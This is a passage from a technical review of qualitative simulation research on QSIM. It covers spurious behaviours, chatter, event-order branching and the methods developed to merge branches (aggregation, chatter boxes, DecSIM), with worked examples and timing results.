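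x″ = −H(x),

where H is any increasing function that equals zero at x = 0. The spring may grow stiffer or softer as it stretches.

The block starts in the middle, moving right at its greatest velocity, V\*. QSIM predicts the first swing in each direction without branching:

| Moment | Displacement | Velocity | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | zero, increasing | V\*, steady | zero, decreasing |
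| Furthest right | new positive landmark, steady | zero, decreasing | new negative landmark, steady |
| Back through the middle | zero, decreasing | new negative landmark, steady | zero, increasing |
| Furthest left | new negative landmark, steady | zero, increasing | new positive landmark, steady |

As the block returns from the left, its displacement and acceleration both approach zero. They must reach it together, because their zeros are corresponding values. Meanwhile, the velocity rises towards V\*, but no constraint determines when it gets there, so QSIM predicts three possible behaviours. If the velocity reaches V\* just as the block reaches the middle, the oscillation repeats exactly. If the velocity is still below V\* at that point, the oscillation has shrunk, and if it has already passed V\*, the oscillation has grown.

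Only the steady oscillation is possible. Define the total energy as

E = ½v² + ∫₀ˣ H(y) dy.

Differentiating gives

dE/dt = v × v′ + H(x) × x′ = v × (−H(x)) + H(x) × v = 0,

so the energy never changes. Whenever the block is in the middle, the integral is zero and the energy is just ½v². The speed there must therefore be the same on every pass. The argument uses nothing about H beyond what the constraints already contain, so it covers every spring in the family. For all of them, the growing and shrinking oscillations are spurious.

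Measurements would show which of the filling tank's three endings occurs, but two of the spring's three branches can be ruled out without any measurements.

The program also branches again on each cycle. It can't record that an oscillation is the shrinking kind, so one predicted behaviour may shrink for a cycle, grow for the next and then shrink again. Kuipers first came across the three-way branch while simulating the spring by hand, and took some time to see that it wasn't simply a bug in the algorithm.

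The impossible branches arise because QSIM works out each state from the one before using only qualitative values. An ordinary numerical simulation also moves from one state to the next, but its values of x and v determine the energy E, which stays the same in the next state apart from rounding and step-size errors. A qualitative state such as "left of the middle, moving right, speeding up" fits many different energies. Even the complete history of qualitative states doesn't contain enough information to exclude the impossible branches.

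The same problem affected other programs of the time. In de Kleer and Brown's notation, one could define W = V − V\* and track its sign. In Forbus's notation, one could name the spring's initial length as a value for comparison. Either step would bring back the ambiguity about which quantity arrives first. Kuipers therefore concluded that none of the existing algorithms could avoid spurious behaviours.

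Adding an explicit energy constraint to the spring's model leaves only the steady oscillation. A physicist would recognise a conservative system and add the constraint at once, but in 1986 Kuipers saw no clear way for a program to derive one for an arbitrary mechanism. As Yilmaz and Say recount, Fouché and Kuipers published an energy filter in 1992 that removes this class of spurious behaviours.

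### What a fixed set of landmarks hides

The three branches appear only because V\* is a landmark. To test what happens without it, Kuipers gave QSIM a different transition table, in which zero is the only finite landmark and the program can't create others. With this table, a quantity can be steady at an unnamed value between landmarks.

Under these rules, the spring starts with zero displacement and a velocity that is positive and steady. One cycle later, its state has the same description, even though the velocity may have been 5 metres per second the first time and 3 the second. Because the descriptions match, the program can join the two states into a loop. Oscillations that stay the same size, grow or shrink all produce this loop.

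Every real oscillation of the block follows the loop, so the loop misses no real behaviour. It also contains no spurious branches. For the frictionless spring, it loses nothing important, because the only real oscillation is the steady one. But the same loop would also describe a spring with friction, whose oscillation dies away. De Kleer and Bobrow had published a cyclic description of such a spring in 1984. Kuipers objected that their description was accurate about the repeated rises and falls but could not express whether the swings were getting smaller.

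This is an early case of a coarse description that keeps its coverage guarantee while hiding an important difference, because the guarantee applies only to distinctions the description can express. An engineer who wants to know whether a machine's vibration will die out or grow until something breaks can't find out from a loop that covers both outcomes.

Creating a landmark at each peak restores the distinction, as it does for the bouncing ball, and QSIM doesn't need to know in advance which values will matter. It can also record corresponding values for new landmarks, which a substitute variable such as W = V − V\* doesn't provide. If f + g = h and a program shifts each variable by its own landmark, it has no constraint relating the shifted variables unless it works out the algebra. Without that constraint, it would have to keep all eight combinations in the earlier ADD example, where QSIM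 keeps four.

Each new landmark, however, adds a value that later states can be above, below or equal to. If the spring's second peak velocity is below the first, the third may be below both, equal to the lower one, between the two, equal to the higher one, or above both. QSIM has no filter for energy, so it can't reject the impossible cases, and the tree grows without end.

Hall thought this drawback outweighed the benefit. He proposed choosing the landmarks in advance, and for the spring he suggested just one extra landmark, the initial velocity. He estimated that this would cut the branching at each point by about a factor of three, and the behaviours would fit in a finite graph. The program could still determine whether a swing was larger or smaller than the first. But if the peak velocity fell to half its initial value and then recovered to three quarters, both peaks would lie between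 zero and the initial velocity, and the description would not show that the oscillation had begun to grow again.

Hall's proposal also requires knowing beforehand which comparisons will matter. QSIM avoids this by naming every peak and trough, needed or not. The resulting trees soon became the main difficulty. In *Self-Calibrating Models for Dynamic Monitoring and Diagnosis*, Kuipers (1993) wrote that the mathematical problems of keeping the coverage guarantee while producing a manageable set of predictions had dominated QSIM's development since.

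## The first methods for merging branches, 1986 to 1991

QSIM's trees would have been too large even without spurious behaviours. Many branches are real, meaning that some system that fits the model follows each of them, but they differ in irrelevant ways. Fouché and Kuipers, in *Abstracting Irrelevant Distinctions in Qualitative Simulation*, treated these irrelevant differences as a separate problem. They studied many envisionments and traced most of the excess branches to two causes, chatter and event-order branching.

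### Chatter in a pair of tanks

Suppose a tap fills an upper tank at a constant rate, the upper tank drains into a lower one, and the lower one drains away. Both start empty. Write A and B for the amounts of water in the upper and lower tanks, and N for the net flow into the lower tank. Then

N = f(A) − g(B),

where f and g are increasing functions that nobody has measured. While both tanks fill, f(A) and g(B) both rise, so N is the difference between two rising quantities, and the constraints don't determine its direction.

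N starts at zero and rises, and at some moment it may become steady. It may then rise again, fall, or stay steady, and the same three outcomes are possible each time it becomes steady again. Clancy and Kuipers (1997), in *Static and dynamic abstraction solves the problem of chatter in qualitative simulation*, define a chatter branch as this three-way split. Ten such moments can produce up to 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences, and the two tanks keep filling in all of them.

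Some tanks do behave like this. Where the lower tank is narrow, its level rises quickly, so its outflow does too, and N falls. Where the tank is wide, the outflow grows slowly and N may recover. A tank with several bulges can therefore produce several peaks in N. Hall nevertheless classed chatter as spurious because he started from exact equations, and N has only one peak if each outflow is proportional to the amount of water.

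Because QSIM only filters out transitions, a variable with no effective constraint keeps all its possible transitions. Wiegand proposed an algorithm that instead assumes an event persists until another event changes it. In QSIM, chatter can also spread, because once a chattering variable changes direction, a quantity that depended on that direction may lose its own constraint and begin to chatter too. When Clancy and Kuipers simulated three tanks joined in a row by tubes, the net flow into the middle tank chattered endlessly while everything else changed uniformly, so they had to stop the program at an arbitrary limit.

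### The order of unrelated events

Suppose two unconnected tanks fill from separate taps, and each has a line painted on its side. Tank 1 may reach its line first, tank 2 may, or both may at the same moment. If nobody knows the flow rates, all three orders are possible, and all three lead to the same state, with both levels above their lines.

This is event-order branching. It is finite, unlike chatter, but it grows quickly. Counting ties, three tanks allow 13 orders, four allow 75 and five allow 541. Each tank behaves the same way in every order, passing its line once.

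In 1986, Brian Williams proposed a way to avoid generating these orders. As Fouché and Kuipers describe it, his program, TCP, built a separate history for each variable and added a time relation between two events only where that relation was relevant. For the painted tanks, it would need two short histories ("below the line, at the line, above it") and no record of which tank reached the line first.

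This works best when the program can extend one variable's history without first settling another's. Feedback makes that difficult. For example, a room's temperature controls its thermostat and the thermostat controls the temperature, so the program cannot extend either history far without the other. Fouché and Kuipers reported that TCP had trouble with feedback systems, which QSIM handles naturally. But TCP could give causal explanations, because it kept track of which facts each conclusion depended on.

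### Using second derivatives

*Taming Intractible Branching in Qualitative Simulation* (Kuipers and Chiu, 1987) presents two remedies for chatter. One gives a stronger result but requires extra assumptions. When N is steady, its second derivative, N″, usually determines what happens next. If N″ is negative, N is at a peak and must fall; if N″ is positive, N is at a trough and must rise. If N″ is zero, the program can check the third derivative.

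QSIM derives an expression for the sign of N″ from the constraints. Write P = f(A) for the upper tank's outflow and Q = g(B) for the lower tank's. Then

N″ = P″ − Q″.

The model contains no information about P″ or Q″, so the program assumes that two quantities related by an M⁺ constraint have second derivatives of the same sign (the *sign-equality assumption*). It can then replace P″ with A″ and Q″ with B″. The net flow into the upper tank is decreasing, so A″ is negative. B″ is the rate of change of N, which is zero because N is steady at that moment. N″ therefore has the sign of a negative quantity minus zero, which is negative.

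So N can have a peak but never a trough, which means it can have only one peak. This reduces the endless branches to one behaviour, in which N rises, peaks and falls to zero.

The assumption is exact for linear systems, as Hall pointed out, but elsewhere it can make QSIM delete a real behaviour. Differentiating Q = g(B) twice shows why:

Q″ = g′(B) × B″ + g″(B) × (B′)².

When N is steady and the lower tank is still filling, B″ is zero and B′ is positive. The program then treats Q″ as zero, which is correct only if g″(B) is zero.

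Say (1997), in *Limitations Imposed by the Sign-Equality Assumption in Qualitative Simulation*, worked out what this implies for the shape of the tank. Water leaves through a hole at a rate proportional to the square root of its level. In an ordinary upright cylinder, the outflow therefore grows more and more slowly as the tank fills, so g″ is negative at every level and the method's justification does not apply. For g″ to be zero over a range of levels, the tank must narrow towards the top, with a cross-section inversely proportional to the square root of the height.

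If both tanks are upright cylinders, P″ is negative but −Q″ is positive. Adding their signs gives "?", whereas the program had found a minus. The program's prediction may still be right for particular cylinders, but the coverage theorem no longer supports it.

Say also examined a pair of tanks joined by a tube, with a constant inflow to one and a hole in the other. For this system, the program applies the assumption to both the pressure in the second tank and the outflow from it. The pressure is proportional to the water level, and the outflow is proportional to the level's square root. When the amount of water is increasing, the second derivatives of pressure and outflow with respect to that amount can't both be zero, so no tank whose level varies smoothly with the amount of water satisfies both requirements.

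The method also gives no answer when N″ is the difference between two positive quantities, because its sign is then unknown and the program must branch as before. According to Clancy and Kuipers, derivative constraints removed the chatter from every variable in the row of three tanks except the net flow into the middle tank.

### Ignoring a direction of change

In Kuipers and Chiu's other remedy, the modeller names the variables likely to chatter, and QSIM stops distinguishing their directions of change. For N, "positive and increasing", "positive and steady" and "positive and decreasing" all become "positive", so the three branches become one. Hall explains that the program still checks that at least one direction of change would satisfy the constraints.

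This requires no assumption about the shape of f or g and doesn't exclude any real behaviour. Hall objected that whether someone cares about a direction doesn't affect whether the predictions are spurious. That is true, but even a list of only real behaviours can be too long, and dropping an unimportant distinction shortens it.

QSIM ignores the direction throughout the simulation, even though a variable may chatter in one period and have a definite direction in another. That definite direction could have ruled out some branches, so the program may predict additional spurious behaviours without it. The two remedies can also interfere with each other, because the expression for one variable's second derivative may depend on a direction that the modeller has set the program to ignore.

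Ignoring directions also fails to remove branches when a variable keeps crossing a landmark. For example, if the model includes N's rate of change as a separate variable, that rate passes through zero every time N turns, so its magnitude changes as well as its direction.

### Turning a repeated cycle into one process

A simulation can also become long because the same steps repeat. Weld's *Combining Discrete and Continuous Process Models* presents PEPTIDE, a program that handles such repetition in molecular genetics. In one example, an enzyme digests a strand of DNA by binding to its right end, removing the last segment, floating free and binding again. A step-by-step simulation has to repeat this cycle for every segment.

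PEPTIDE starts the same way, but it detects that the second binding repeats the first. It distinguishes categories, such as bound or free, from ordered quantities, such as the length of the strand. Two steps count as the same if the molecules involved match in all their categories, even if their ordered quantities differ. The second binding differs from the first only in the strand's length, so the program has found a cycle.

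The program then replaces the cycle with a continuous process that has the same net effect as one turn, a decrease in length. This process can run as long as there is a free strand and a free enzyme. The program infers that the decrease must continue until the length reaches zero and the strand disappears. Weld calls this technique *aggregation*.

If the container holds many strands, PEPTIDE finds a second cycle that contains the first. Each repetition of this outer cycle consists of a binding, a cut and the continuous process that removes the rest of the strand, and it leaves one strand fewer. The same reasoning shows that all the strands eventually disappear. Weld tested the program on a dozen problems, some considerably more complex than this one.

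Unlike the loop for the oscillating spring, Weld's process keeps the net change per turn, so it can predict an end. However, it replaces the individual steps with a continuous change. If an enzyme removed two segments at a time, a strand of eight would shrink to six and then four, but a continuous decrease would also pass through five.

PEPTIDE can miss a cycle when the process keeps creating new ordered quantities. No improvement could make it recognise every case, because its modelling language can describe any Turing machine, and no program can always determine whether a Turing machine will stop.

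### Grouping states with equal magnitudes

Fouché and Kuipers wanted a method that required neither algebra nor a list of troublesome variables, and they applied it to the finished results of a simulation. Behaviours were hard to compare because a landmark that QSIM creates along one behaviour has no counterpart in the others. They therefore extended QSIM to produce envisionments with fixed landmarks, accepting the loss of detail that Kuipers had shown with the spring.

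In an envisionment, chatter appears as many short loops among states that differ only in directions of change. Their first algorithm puts two states in the same class if every variable has the same magnitude in both. It then replaces each class with an *aggregate state*, a single state that stands for all its members:

1. Each variable keeps the magnitude it has throughout the class.
2. If a variable has the same direction in every member, it keeps that direction. Otherwise the algorithm marks its direction as ignored.
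3. Arrows that enter or leave the class now enter or leave the aggregate state, and arrows inside the class disappear.

If the surrounding arrows fit neither a single moment nor a single interval, the algorithm makes two copies of the aggregate state, a moment followed by an interval.

Their example is a chemical reactor in which substance A turns into B, B into C, and C into D. Writing a, b, c and d for the concentrations,

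a′ = −k₁a, b′ = k₁a − k₂b, c′ = k₂b − k₃c, d′ = k₃c.

Only A is present at the start. The concentrations of B and C each rise and then fall, but their rates of change, b′ and c′, chatter. The algorithm sorted the graph's 22 states into eight classes:

| Class | States merged | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | only A is present |
| 2 | 3 | B and C both rise |
| 3 | 1 | B peaks while C still rises |
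| 4 | 1 | B and C peak together |
| 5 | 3 | B falls while C still rises |
| 6 | 3 | C peaks while B falls |
| 7 | 9 | B and C both fall |
| 8 | 1 | only D remains |

Class 7 has nine states because b′ and c′ can each be increasing, steady or decreasing. In class 2, only the direction of c′ is uncertain, so it has three.

Two behaviours remain. In one, B peaks before C, and the reactor passes through every class except class 4. In the other, B and C peak at the same time, and the reactor goes from class 2 through class 4 to class 7.

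Simultaneous peaks are impossible. At such a moment b′ and c′ would both be zero, so c″ would be zero too, and c‴ would equal −k₁²k₂a, which is negative. That would make c′ negative just before and just after the moment, but C is supposed to be rising before its peak. The spurious behaviour in the merged graph was already present in the original.

Merging can also add spurious behaviours. If two routes enter and leave a class by different arrows, the aggregate state lets either entrance lead to either exit, even if the original graph has no path between them. But merging never removes a behaviour, because every original path still has its entrance and its exit. The result is an *over-approximation*, a description that includes everything the system can do and possibly more.

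The aggregate state also loses detail about directions. An "ignored" direction may stand for all three possibilities or only two, and the merged graph doesn't show which. But the algorithm is more selective than Kuipers and Chiu's method, because it ignores a direction only in the classes where that direction varies.

### Merging paths that differ only in order

Fouché and Kuipers's second algorithm deals with event-order branching. It looks for a part of the graph with one entry and one exit, where the system must arrive at the same state whichever path it takes. Such a part has to meet four conditions:

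- It contains no loops.
- It connects to the rest of the graph only through its entry and exit.
- At least two arrows leave the entry, and at least two reach the exit.
- Every state in it leads to the exit.

For each path from entry to exit, the algorithm writes out the history of every variable and shortens it. On the path where tank 2 reaches its painted line before tank 1 does, tank 1 is below its own line and rising in the interval before that moment, at the moment itself, and in the interval after it. The algorithm replaces these three identical entries with one, so tank 1's *concise history* is "below the line, at the line, above it".

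Two paths are equivalent if every variable has the same concise history in both. The three paths for the painted tanks are equivalent, so the algorithm replaces them with one. It places the concise histories side by side and extends the shorter ones by repeating their last values. As a result, two events may appear in the same state even though either could happen first. The program labels these states so that readers don't assume the events are simultaneous.

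The algorithm then searches the smaller graph again, since merging several small parts may reveal a larger one to merge. It stops when it finds no more. It can't merge a part that still contains loops, including those caused by chatter.

### Four reactions in a row

Adding a fifth substance to the reactor gives the chain A to B to C to D to E. Fouché and Kuipers used second- and third-derivative constraints to suppress chatter in this example. Each reaction runs at a rate proportional to a concentration, so the system is linear and the sign-equality assumption is safe. Even with these constraints, the envisionment contained 39 behaviours.

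In all 39 behaviours, the concentration of A falls towards zero, those of B, C and D each rise to a peak and then fall towards zero, and that of E rises towards A's initial concentration. The behaviours differ only in the order of turning points within five pairs, which the model does not determine.

One of these pairs is the moment when C is falling fastest and the moment when D peaks. If D turns into E quickly, little D accumulates, and it peaks soon after C, before C's steepest fall. If D turns into E slowly, it keeps accumulating and peaks after C's steepest fall. Both orders can occur in a real system, depending on the rate constants.

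On its first pass, the algorithm found four parts of the graph that each had one entry and one exit. Within each part, all the paths had the same concise histories, so a single new state could replace everything between the entry and the exit. The second pass found one larger part with the same property, and merging it reduced the whole graph to a single chain.

The simulation took about 80 seconds and the merging about 20. Fouché and Kuipers used these times to answer Williams, who had argued that a program must avoid event-order branching during the simulation or face a combinatorial explosion. They accepted the argument in theory but said that, in the systems they had simulated, this branching had never caused a major problem during the simulation, only in interpreting the results. However, a reactor with five substances is weak evidence about much larger systems, and a method that starts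 from the finished graph cannot be used if the simulation never finishes. Clancy (1993) instead merged chattering states during the simulation.

### The lost orders

The single chain is much easier to read than 39 behaviours, but it loses information, and part of that loss can be measured. Each of the five pairs has three possible orders, since either event may come first or both may happen together. If the pairs were independent, they would allow 3⁵, or 243, combinations. The simulation left 39, about 16 per cent. Some of the other 204 may be contradictory, such as any that put X before Y, Y before Z and Z before X, and the constraints rule out the rest.

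The merged chain doesn't show which 39 combinations the simulation allowed. It is consistent with all of them, so it still covers every behaviour the original graph did. But it is also consistent with combinations the simulation ruled out, and someone who has only the chain must treat those as possible.

This matters when a hazard depends on order. Suppose one of the painted tanks holds coolant and the other holds fuel, and an accident can happen only if the fuel reaches its line first. The model specifies that the tanks are identical and that the coolant tap runs at least as fast as the fuel tap. The simulation then predicts two behaviours, one in which the coolant reaches its line first and one in which both liquids reach their lines together. Each tank has the same concise history in both, so the algorithm merges the two behaviours. The original graph rules out the accident, but the merged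 graph can't because it omits the order in which the liquids arrive.

After the merger, an engineer can still answer questions about a single variable. In the reactor, the chain alone shows that D's concentration peaks only once, which rules out a second surge of D. But if a hazard depends on whether C's steepest fall comes before D's peak, the engineer has to go back to the 39 behaviours, which is possible only if the program has kept them.

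## Merging branches while the simulation runs, 1993 to 1999

Fouché and Kuipers's algorithms work only on a finished graph, and some simulations never produce one. In the row of three connected tanks, which Clancy and Kuipers call the W tube, QSIM adds a new landmark each time the net flow into the middle tank becomes steady. The tree therefore keeps gaining states that differ from all the earlier ones, and merging can never begin.

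Other simulations would finish, but only after an impractical amount of work. *Solving Complexity and Ambiguity Problems within Qualitative Simulation* (Clancy, 1997) gives the example of an eight-cylinder engine. If the model doesn't fix the order in which the spark plugs fire, a simulator has to list more than 500,000 possible orders, including those in which some plugs fire at the same time.

Merging branches only at the end also wastes work in simulations that do finish. The two painted tanks can pass their lines in three possible orders, so QSIM simulates everything that follows three times. If five more pairs of unordered events come later, it simulates the last stage 729 times. A program that merges each set of branches as soon as they meet again simulates the last stage once.

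### Continuing from a single state

In 1993, Clancy and Kuipers, in *Behavior Abstraction for Tractable Simulation*, proposed merging branches in this way. Their method, *behaviour aggregation*, has four steps:

1. Find equivalent states in different branches. Every variable must have the same direction of change in each state, and the same magnitude relative to the landmarks that all the branches share. The comparison ignores any landmark that QSIM created after the branches split.
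2. Combine the equivalent states into one. The program keeps a landmark created since the split only if it can match it with one in each of the other branches. Matching landmarks must lie between the same two shared landmarks, and QSIM must have created them for the same reason, such as a change of direction. The program drops the rest.
3. Check that the equivalent states span a subtree, meaning that every path from the split passes through one of them.
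4. Replace everything between the split and those states with one aggregate state, and continue the simulation from the combined state alone.

For the painted tanks, the three orders end in equivalent states that span the subtree, so one aggregate state replaces the three orders.

Under the spanning condition, the program can't merge a split if any path from it never reaches the common state. This happens, for example, if tank 1 might overflow before tank 2 reaches its line. The condition preserves a branch that ends differently from its neighbours, but that one branch can also prevent the others from merging.

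Behaviour aggregation keeps the coverage guarantee because the combined state is equivalent to each of the states it replaces, so whatever could follow any of them can also follow the combined state.

### Three levels of detail

Fouché and Kuipers merged paths only if each variable went through the same values in the same order on every path. Behaviour aggregation drops this requirement. Clancy and Kuipers showed the difference on a variant of a proportional-integral controller, which corrects a quantity such as temperature based on both the current error and the error accumulated over time.

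At one point in the simulation, the accumulated error is heading towards I-0, a landmark below zero. It may go past I-0 before turning back, turn back before reaching it, or turn back exactly there. QSIM adds the turning points on either side of I-0 as new landmarks, I-5 and I-7. When the branches later become equivalent again, the program drops both new landmarks because neither has a match in the other branches.

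The aggregate state describes each variable separately, at three levels of detail:

| Level | What it contains | Accumulated error in the controller |
|---|---|---|
| History graph | every distinct sequence of values, with a common start and end | three routes: past I-0, short of it, or exactly to it |
| Single history | one sequence, with a wider value wherever the routes differ | turns back somewhere below zero |
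| Summary value | one range that includes every value in the history | the full range over the merged interval |

QSIM's ordinary display uses the single history, and some of its filters use the summary value. None of the three levels records the relative timing of events in different variables. In the earlier coolant and fuel example, even the history graphs would not show which liquid reached its line first.

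The controller's simulation contains another split, with two branches, that the program can also merge. The program can merge both splits, either one alone, or neither, which gives four possible trees. These form part of a lattice that runs from the coarsest description to the most detailed. The program produces the coarsest tree first and works out a more detailed one only when the user asks.

### A hazard at a dropped landmark

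Suppose the accumulated error sets the position of a valve, and the valve's seal loosens further whenever the valve swings beyond its previous extreme. To find out whether the seal will loosen again, an engineer has to compare a later turning point with the one at I-5. The unmerged tree includes that comparison. Merging removes I-5 from the landmarks, so the engineer can't even state the question in terms of the merged tree.

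I-0 existed before the split, so it is kept. The engineer can still ask whether the error goes past I-0, but the single history places the error only "somewhere below zero", which includes values on both sides of I-0. The history graph separates the three routes, so it shows that going past I-0 is one possibility.

If a modeller knows in advance that a value is dangerous, they can name it in the model. Every branch then shares the value, so behaviour aggregation doesn't drop it. This doesn't work for a value that becomes important only because of what happened earlier in the run, such as the valve's previous extreme. To recover that landmark, the engineer has to request the more detailed tree, which they would do only if they already suspected that the comparison mattered.

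### Putting chatter in a box

The 1993 paper also introduced *chatter box abstraction*. A chatter box is a region in which some variables' directions of change can vary freely while the other variables keep the same qualitative values. The method replaces the whole region with one state.

The program first works out which variables might chatter. Two variables linked by an M⁺ constraint must change direction together, so it puts them in the same group. It rules out any group that contains a constant. It normally also rules out a group if the model has a separate variable for a member's rate of change, because the sign of that rate fixes the member's direction.

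When one of the remaining variables is changing, the program pauses the main simulation and builds a small envisionment from the current state, in which only the directions of the variables suspected of chattering can change. If anything else changes, the program records the new state as an exit and doesn't simulate beyond it. This envisionment is finite because it creates no landmarks. If it contains chatter, the program replaces the chattering region with a single state, marks the chattering directions as "increasing, steady or decreasing", and continues the main simulation from the exits.

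For the W tube, the small envisionment had nine states and three behaviours. It had only one exit, where the flows had balanced, so the main tree contained a single behaviour. Clancy and Kuipers had used derivative constraints to suppress chatter in most of the variables. Without those constraints, seven variables chatter and the envisionment grows to 74 states and 50 behaviours. The method can still put them all in one box, so it doesn't need the sign-equality assumption.

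The box can also extend across a landmark, so it can remove the chatter of a rate of change that keeps crossing zero, which neither of Kuipers and Chiu's remedies could do. The program extends the box automatically across landmarks that QSIM created during the run, but extends it across a landmark in the original model only if the modeller has marked that landmark as one around which chatter may occur.

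### Finding chatter without simulating it

The small envisionment grows exponentially with the number of chattering variables. In *Dynamic Chatter Abstraction*, Clancy and Kuipers avoided building it by using the constraints to work out which variables can chatter.

In the W tube, let P be the flow from the first tank to the middle one, Q the flow from the middle tank to the last, and N the net flow into the middle tank. Then

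N + Q = P.

Just after the start, all three are increasing, so N can chatter, as the net flow did in the pair of tanks.

P is the sum of N and Q, so it must increase while both are increasing. But N can chatter, so it may start to decrease while Q is still increasing, and the sum then no longer fixes P's direction. P also depends on the pressure difference between the first two tanks, which can rise or fall because both pressures are rising. Before marking P as chattering, the program uses QSIM's ordinary filters to check that some complete state satisfies all the constraints.

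The amounts of water don't chatter. For the amount in the first tank to change direction, its net flow must cross zero. The program finds that this could happen only after the middle tank's net flow had started to chatter around zero. The middle tank's net flow could start only after the last tank's, and the last tank's only after the first tank's, so none can start. Clancy points out that simply passing known signs from one constraint to the next would not detect this circular dependency.

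The result is the same seven chattering variables as in an ordinary simulation. The program puts them in one state and uses an extended version of QSIM's transition table to find which states can follow.

One application was a program by Rickel and Porter that builds models from a large botanical knowledge base to answer questions about plants. A user asked what happens to the stomates, the pores in a leaf, when the leaf loses water. Without a way to remove chatter, the simulation produced hundreds of behaviours and no usable answer. With dynamic chatter abstraction, it produced one behaviour, in which the pores narrow as the water decreases. Clancy and Kuipers report that this took about a tenth as long as chatter box abstraction. Later in the same behaviour, after the question has been answered, the size of the pores begins to chatter because the model doesn't specify which of two opposing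 influences is stronger.

The dynamic method is faster but has two disadvantages. It needs separate rules for each type of constraint, whereas chatter box abstraction runs QSIM itself and so automatically uses any new type added to the simulator. The dynamic method also merges across the modeller's landmarks more readily. According to Clancy, the program checks whether a chattering variable could cross a neighbouring landmark and, if so, extends the merged range across it, with a few exceptions. If a landmark represents a dangerous pressure, the modeller therefore needs to mark it as one that the program must not merge across, or a single state may include pressures on both sides of it.

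### What the merged description covers

In their Theorem 2, Clancy and Kuipers state what chatter box abstraction guarantees about trajectories, the actual courses of the quantities over time. The merged description covers every trajectory that the unmerged tree covers, and it may also cover others, but only for the variables that chatter.

The extra trajectories appear because the merged state lists each variable's possible directions separately. Suppose a pump's speed and its power use chatter together, and an M⁺ constraint links them so that they must rise and fall at the same time. The merged state marks each as "increasing, steady or decreasing", so it also fits a trajectory in which the speed rises while the power use falls. An engineer who treats that combination as a sign of a fault would wrongly conclude that a healthy pump could show it.

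Chatter box abstraction keeps the small envisionments it builds. Clancy proves that the merged tree and these envisionments together cover exactly the same trajectories as the unmerged tree, so the engineer can rule out the combination by checking the relevant envisionment.

The dynamic method has no such record. Clancy proves that the method misses no trajectory, but it doesn't trace the paths through the merged region, so in principle it could continue from a state that no path leads to. This never happened in the cases Clancy examined, and both methods gave identical descriptions.

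### Results on existing models

Clancy and Kuipers tested both methods on more than 20 models from various researchers. In each model, both methods marked a variable as chattering exactly where it chattered in an ordinary QSIM run. They published figures for seven of the models:

| Model | Variables (chattering) | Behaviours in an envisionment | Behaviours in the unmerged tree | Behaviours after merging | Seconds, dynamic method | Seconds, chatter box |
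|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W tube | 16 (1) | 3 | more than 1,845 | 1 | 0.9 | 3.4 |
| Glucose and insulin | 11 (2) | 155 | more than 2,807 | 41 | 14 | 52 |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 10 (4) | 43 | more than 1,788 | 12 | 2.3 | 15 |
| Hot and cold water tank | 14 (5) | 24 | more than 601 | 14 | 5.0 | 48.2 |
| Leaf pores | 19 (7) | 509 | more than 2,598 | 1 | 2.4 | 20.5 |
| Cooling plant | 15 (10) | 659 | more than 4,095 | 1 | 7.7 | 418 |
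| Heart | 42 (28) | 689 | more than 2,784 | 200 | 100 | did not finish |

The figures for the unmerged trees are lower bounds because the runs had a limit of 5,000 states, and a higher limit would have made the reductions look larger. The envisionments are a more informative comparison, though each loop in an envisionment stands for any number of repetitions. By that measure, the number of behaviours falls only from three to one for the W tube, but from 659 to one for the cooling plant.

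The heart model still has 200 behaviours after merging. Because the chatter is gone, they all come from events whose order or outcome the model does not determine. Some of the differences between them may be important, like those between the tank's three endings.

The tests used derivative constraints wherever they applied. In a nonlinear model, those constraints may already have deleted real behaviours, and merging would not restore them.

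To see how the methods scale, Clancy simulated cascades in which each tank drains into the next, and measured the time needed to process a single state. With six tanks, chatter box abstraction built an envisionment of 6,759 states in 288 seconds, while the dynamic method took 1.6 seconds. With seven tanks, chatter box abstraction ran out of resources. With ten, the dynamic method took 6.9 seconds, and the older technique of ignoring directions of change took 1,284 seconds.

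### Simulating loosely linked parts separately

With chatter removed, a simulation still branches on the order of events. Behaviour aggregation stops these branches from multiplying later, but it has to generate all the orders before it can merge them. It would still have to generate more than 500,000 orders once for the engine. In *Model Decomposition and Simulation*, Clancy and Kuipers gave this as a reason not to generate the orders at all. They divided the model into components and built a separate behaviour tree for each, an approach later called DecSIM.

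Their first example was a model of how the body regulates glucose and insulin. It has a feedback loop for each substance, and insulin affects how quickly the body removes glucose. Even with chatter box abstraction, QSIM predicted ten behaviours, which included only four distinct behaviours for glucose and one for insulin. The other differences were in the timing of glucose events relative to insulin events. DecSIM produces a separate tree for each substance, with four behaviours for glucose and one for insulin.

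In this model, insulin affects glucose but glucose doesn't affect insulin. The program therefore simulates the insulin loop first, which determines how the variable linking the two loops behaves. That variable must behave the same way in the glucose simulation. Links between the trees record which glucose states can occur with which insulin states.

If glucose also affects insulin production, the program can't simulate either loop first, so it extends both trees in turn. A state in one tree is *globally consistent* if the program can choose one state from every other tree so that all these states agree on their shared variables. The program works out successors only for globally consistent states. It needs to find only one such combination for each state, whereas QSIM lists them all.

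Clancy proved that, if the model is consistent, combining DecSIM's component trees in all the ways their links allow gives exactly the behaviours that QSIM would predict. DecSIM therefore keeps QSIM's coverage guarantee, along with any spurious behaviours that QSIM would have produced. The proof holds however the modeller divides the variables. Clancy also ran both programs on a collection of existing models, divided in various ways, and got identical results.

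Clancy timed DecSIM and QSIM on systems of identical five-variable components in three arrangements. In a cascade, each component affects the next. In a chain, each affects both its neighbours. In a loop, the last component affects the first. The chain and loop simulations never end, so Clancy stopped DecSIM after 40 states per component and QSIM at roughly the same point.

| Arrangement | Components | QSIM: seconds | DecSIM: seconds | QSIM: behaviours | DecSIM: behaviours in all trees |
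|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade | 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2 | 3 |
| Cascade | 9 | 806 | 11.8 | 256 | 29 |
| Chain | 2 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 12 | 16 |
| Chain | 8 | 8,101 | 77 | 1,071 | 228 |
| Loop | 2 | 0.8 | 5.6 | 26 | 42 |
| Loop | 7 | 14,474 | 116 | 917 | 121 |

DecSIM is slower with two components, because linking the trees takes more time than the method saves, but around 70 to 125 times faster with seven or more in these examples. For loops, its running time still grows exponentially, from 49 seconds with six components to 442 with eight, because the program may assign a state to nearly every component before finding that the last one doesn't fit the first, and then has to backtrack.

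These speeds come from models that Clancy chose because they were easy to extend and divide. He had hoped to use larger existing models, but the ones that worked didn't divide well, since modellers had often simplified them so that QSIM could finish. The savings on a realistic system with many loosely linked parts are therefore unknown. They also depend on a good division, which the modeller must make by hand. If the components share nearly all their variables, DecSIM could take longer than QSIM, by a factor of up to the number of components.

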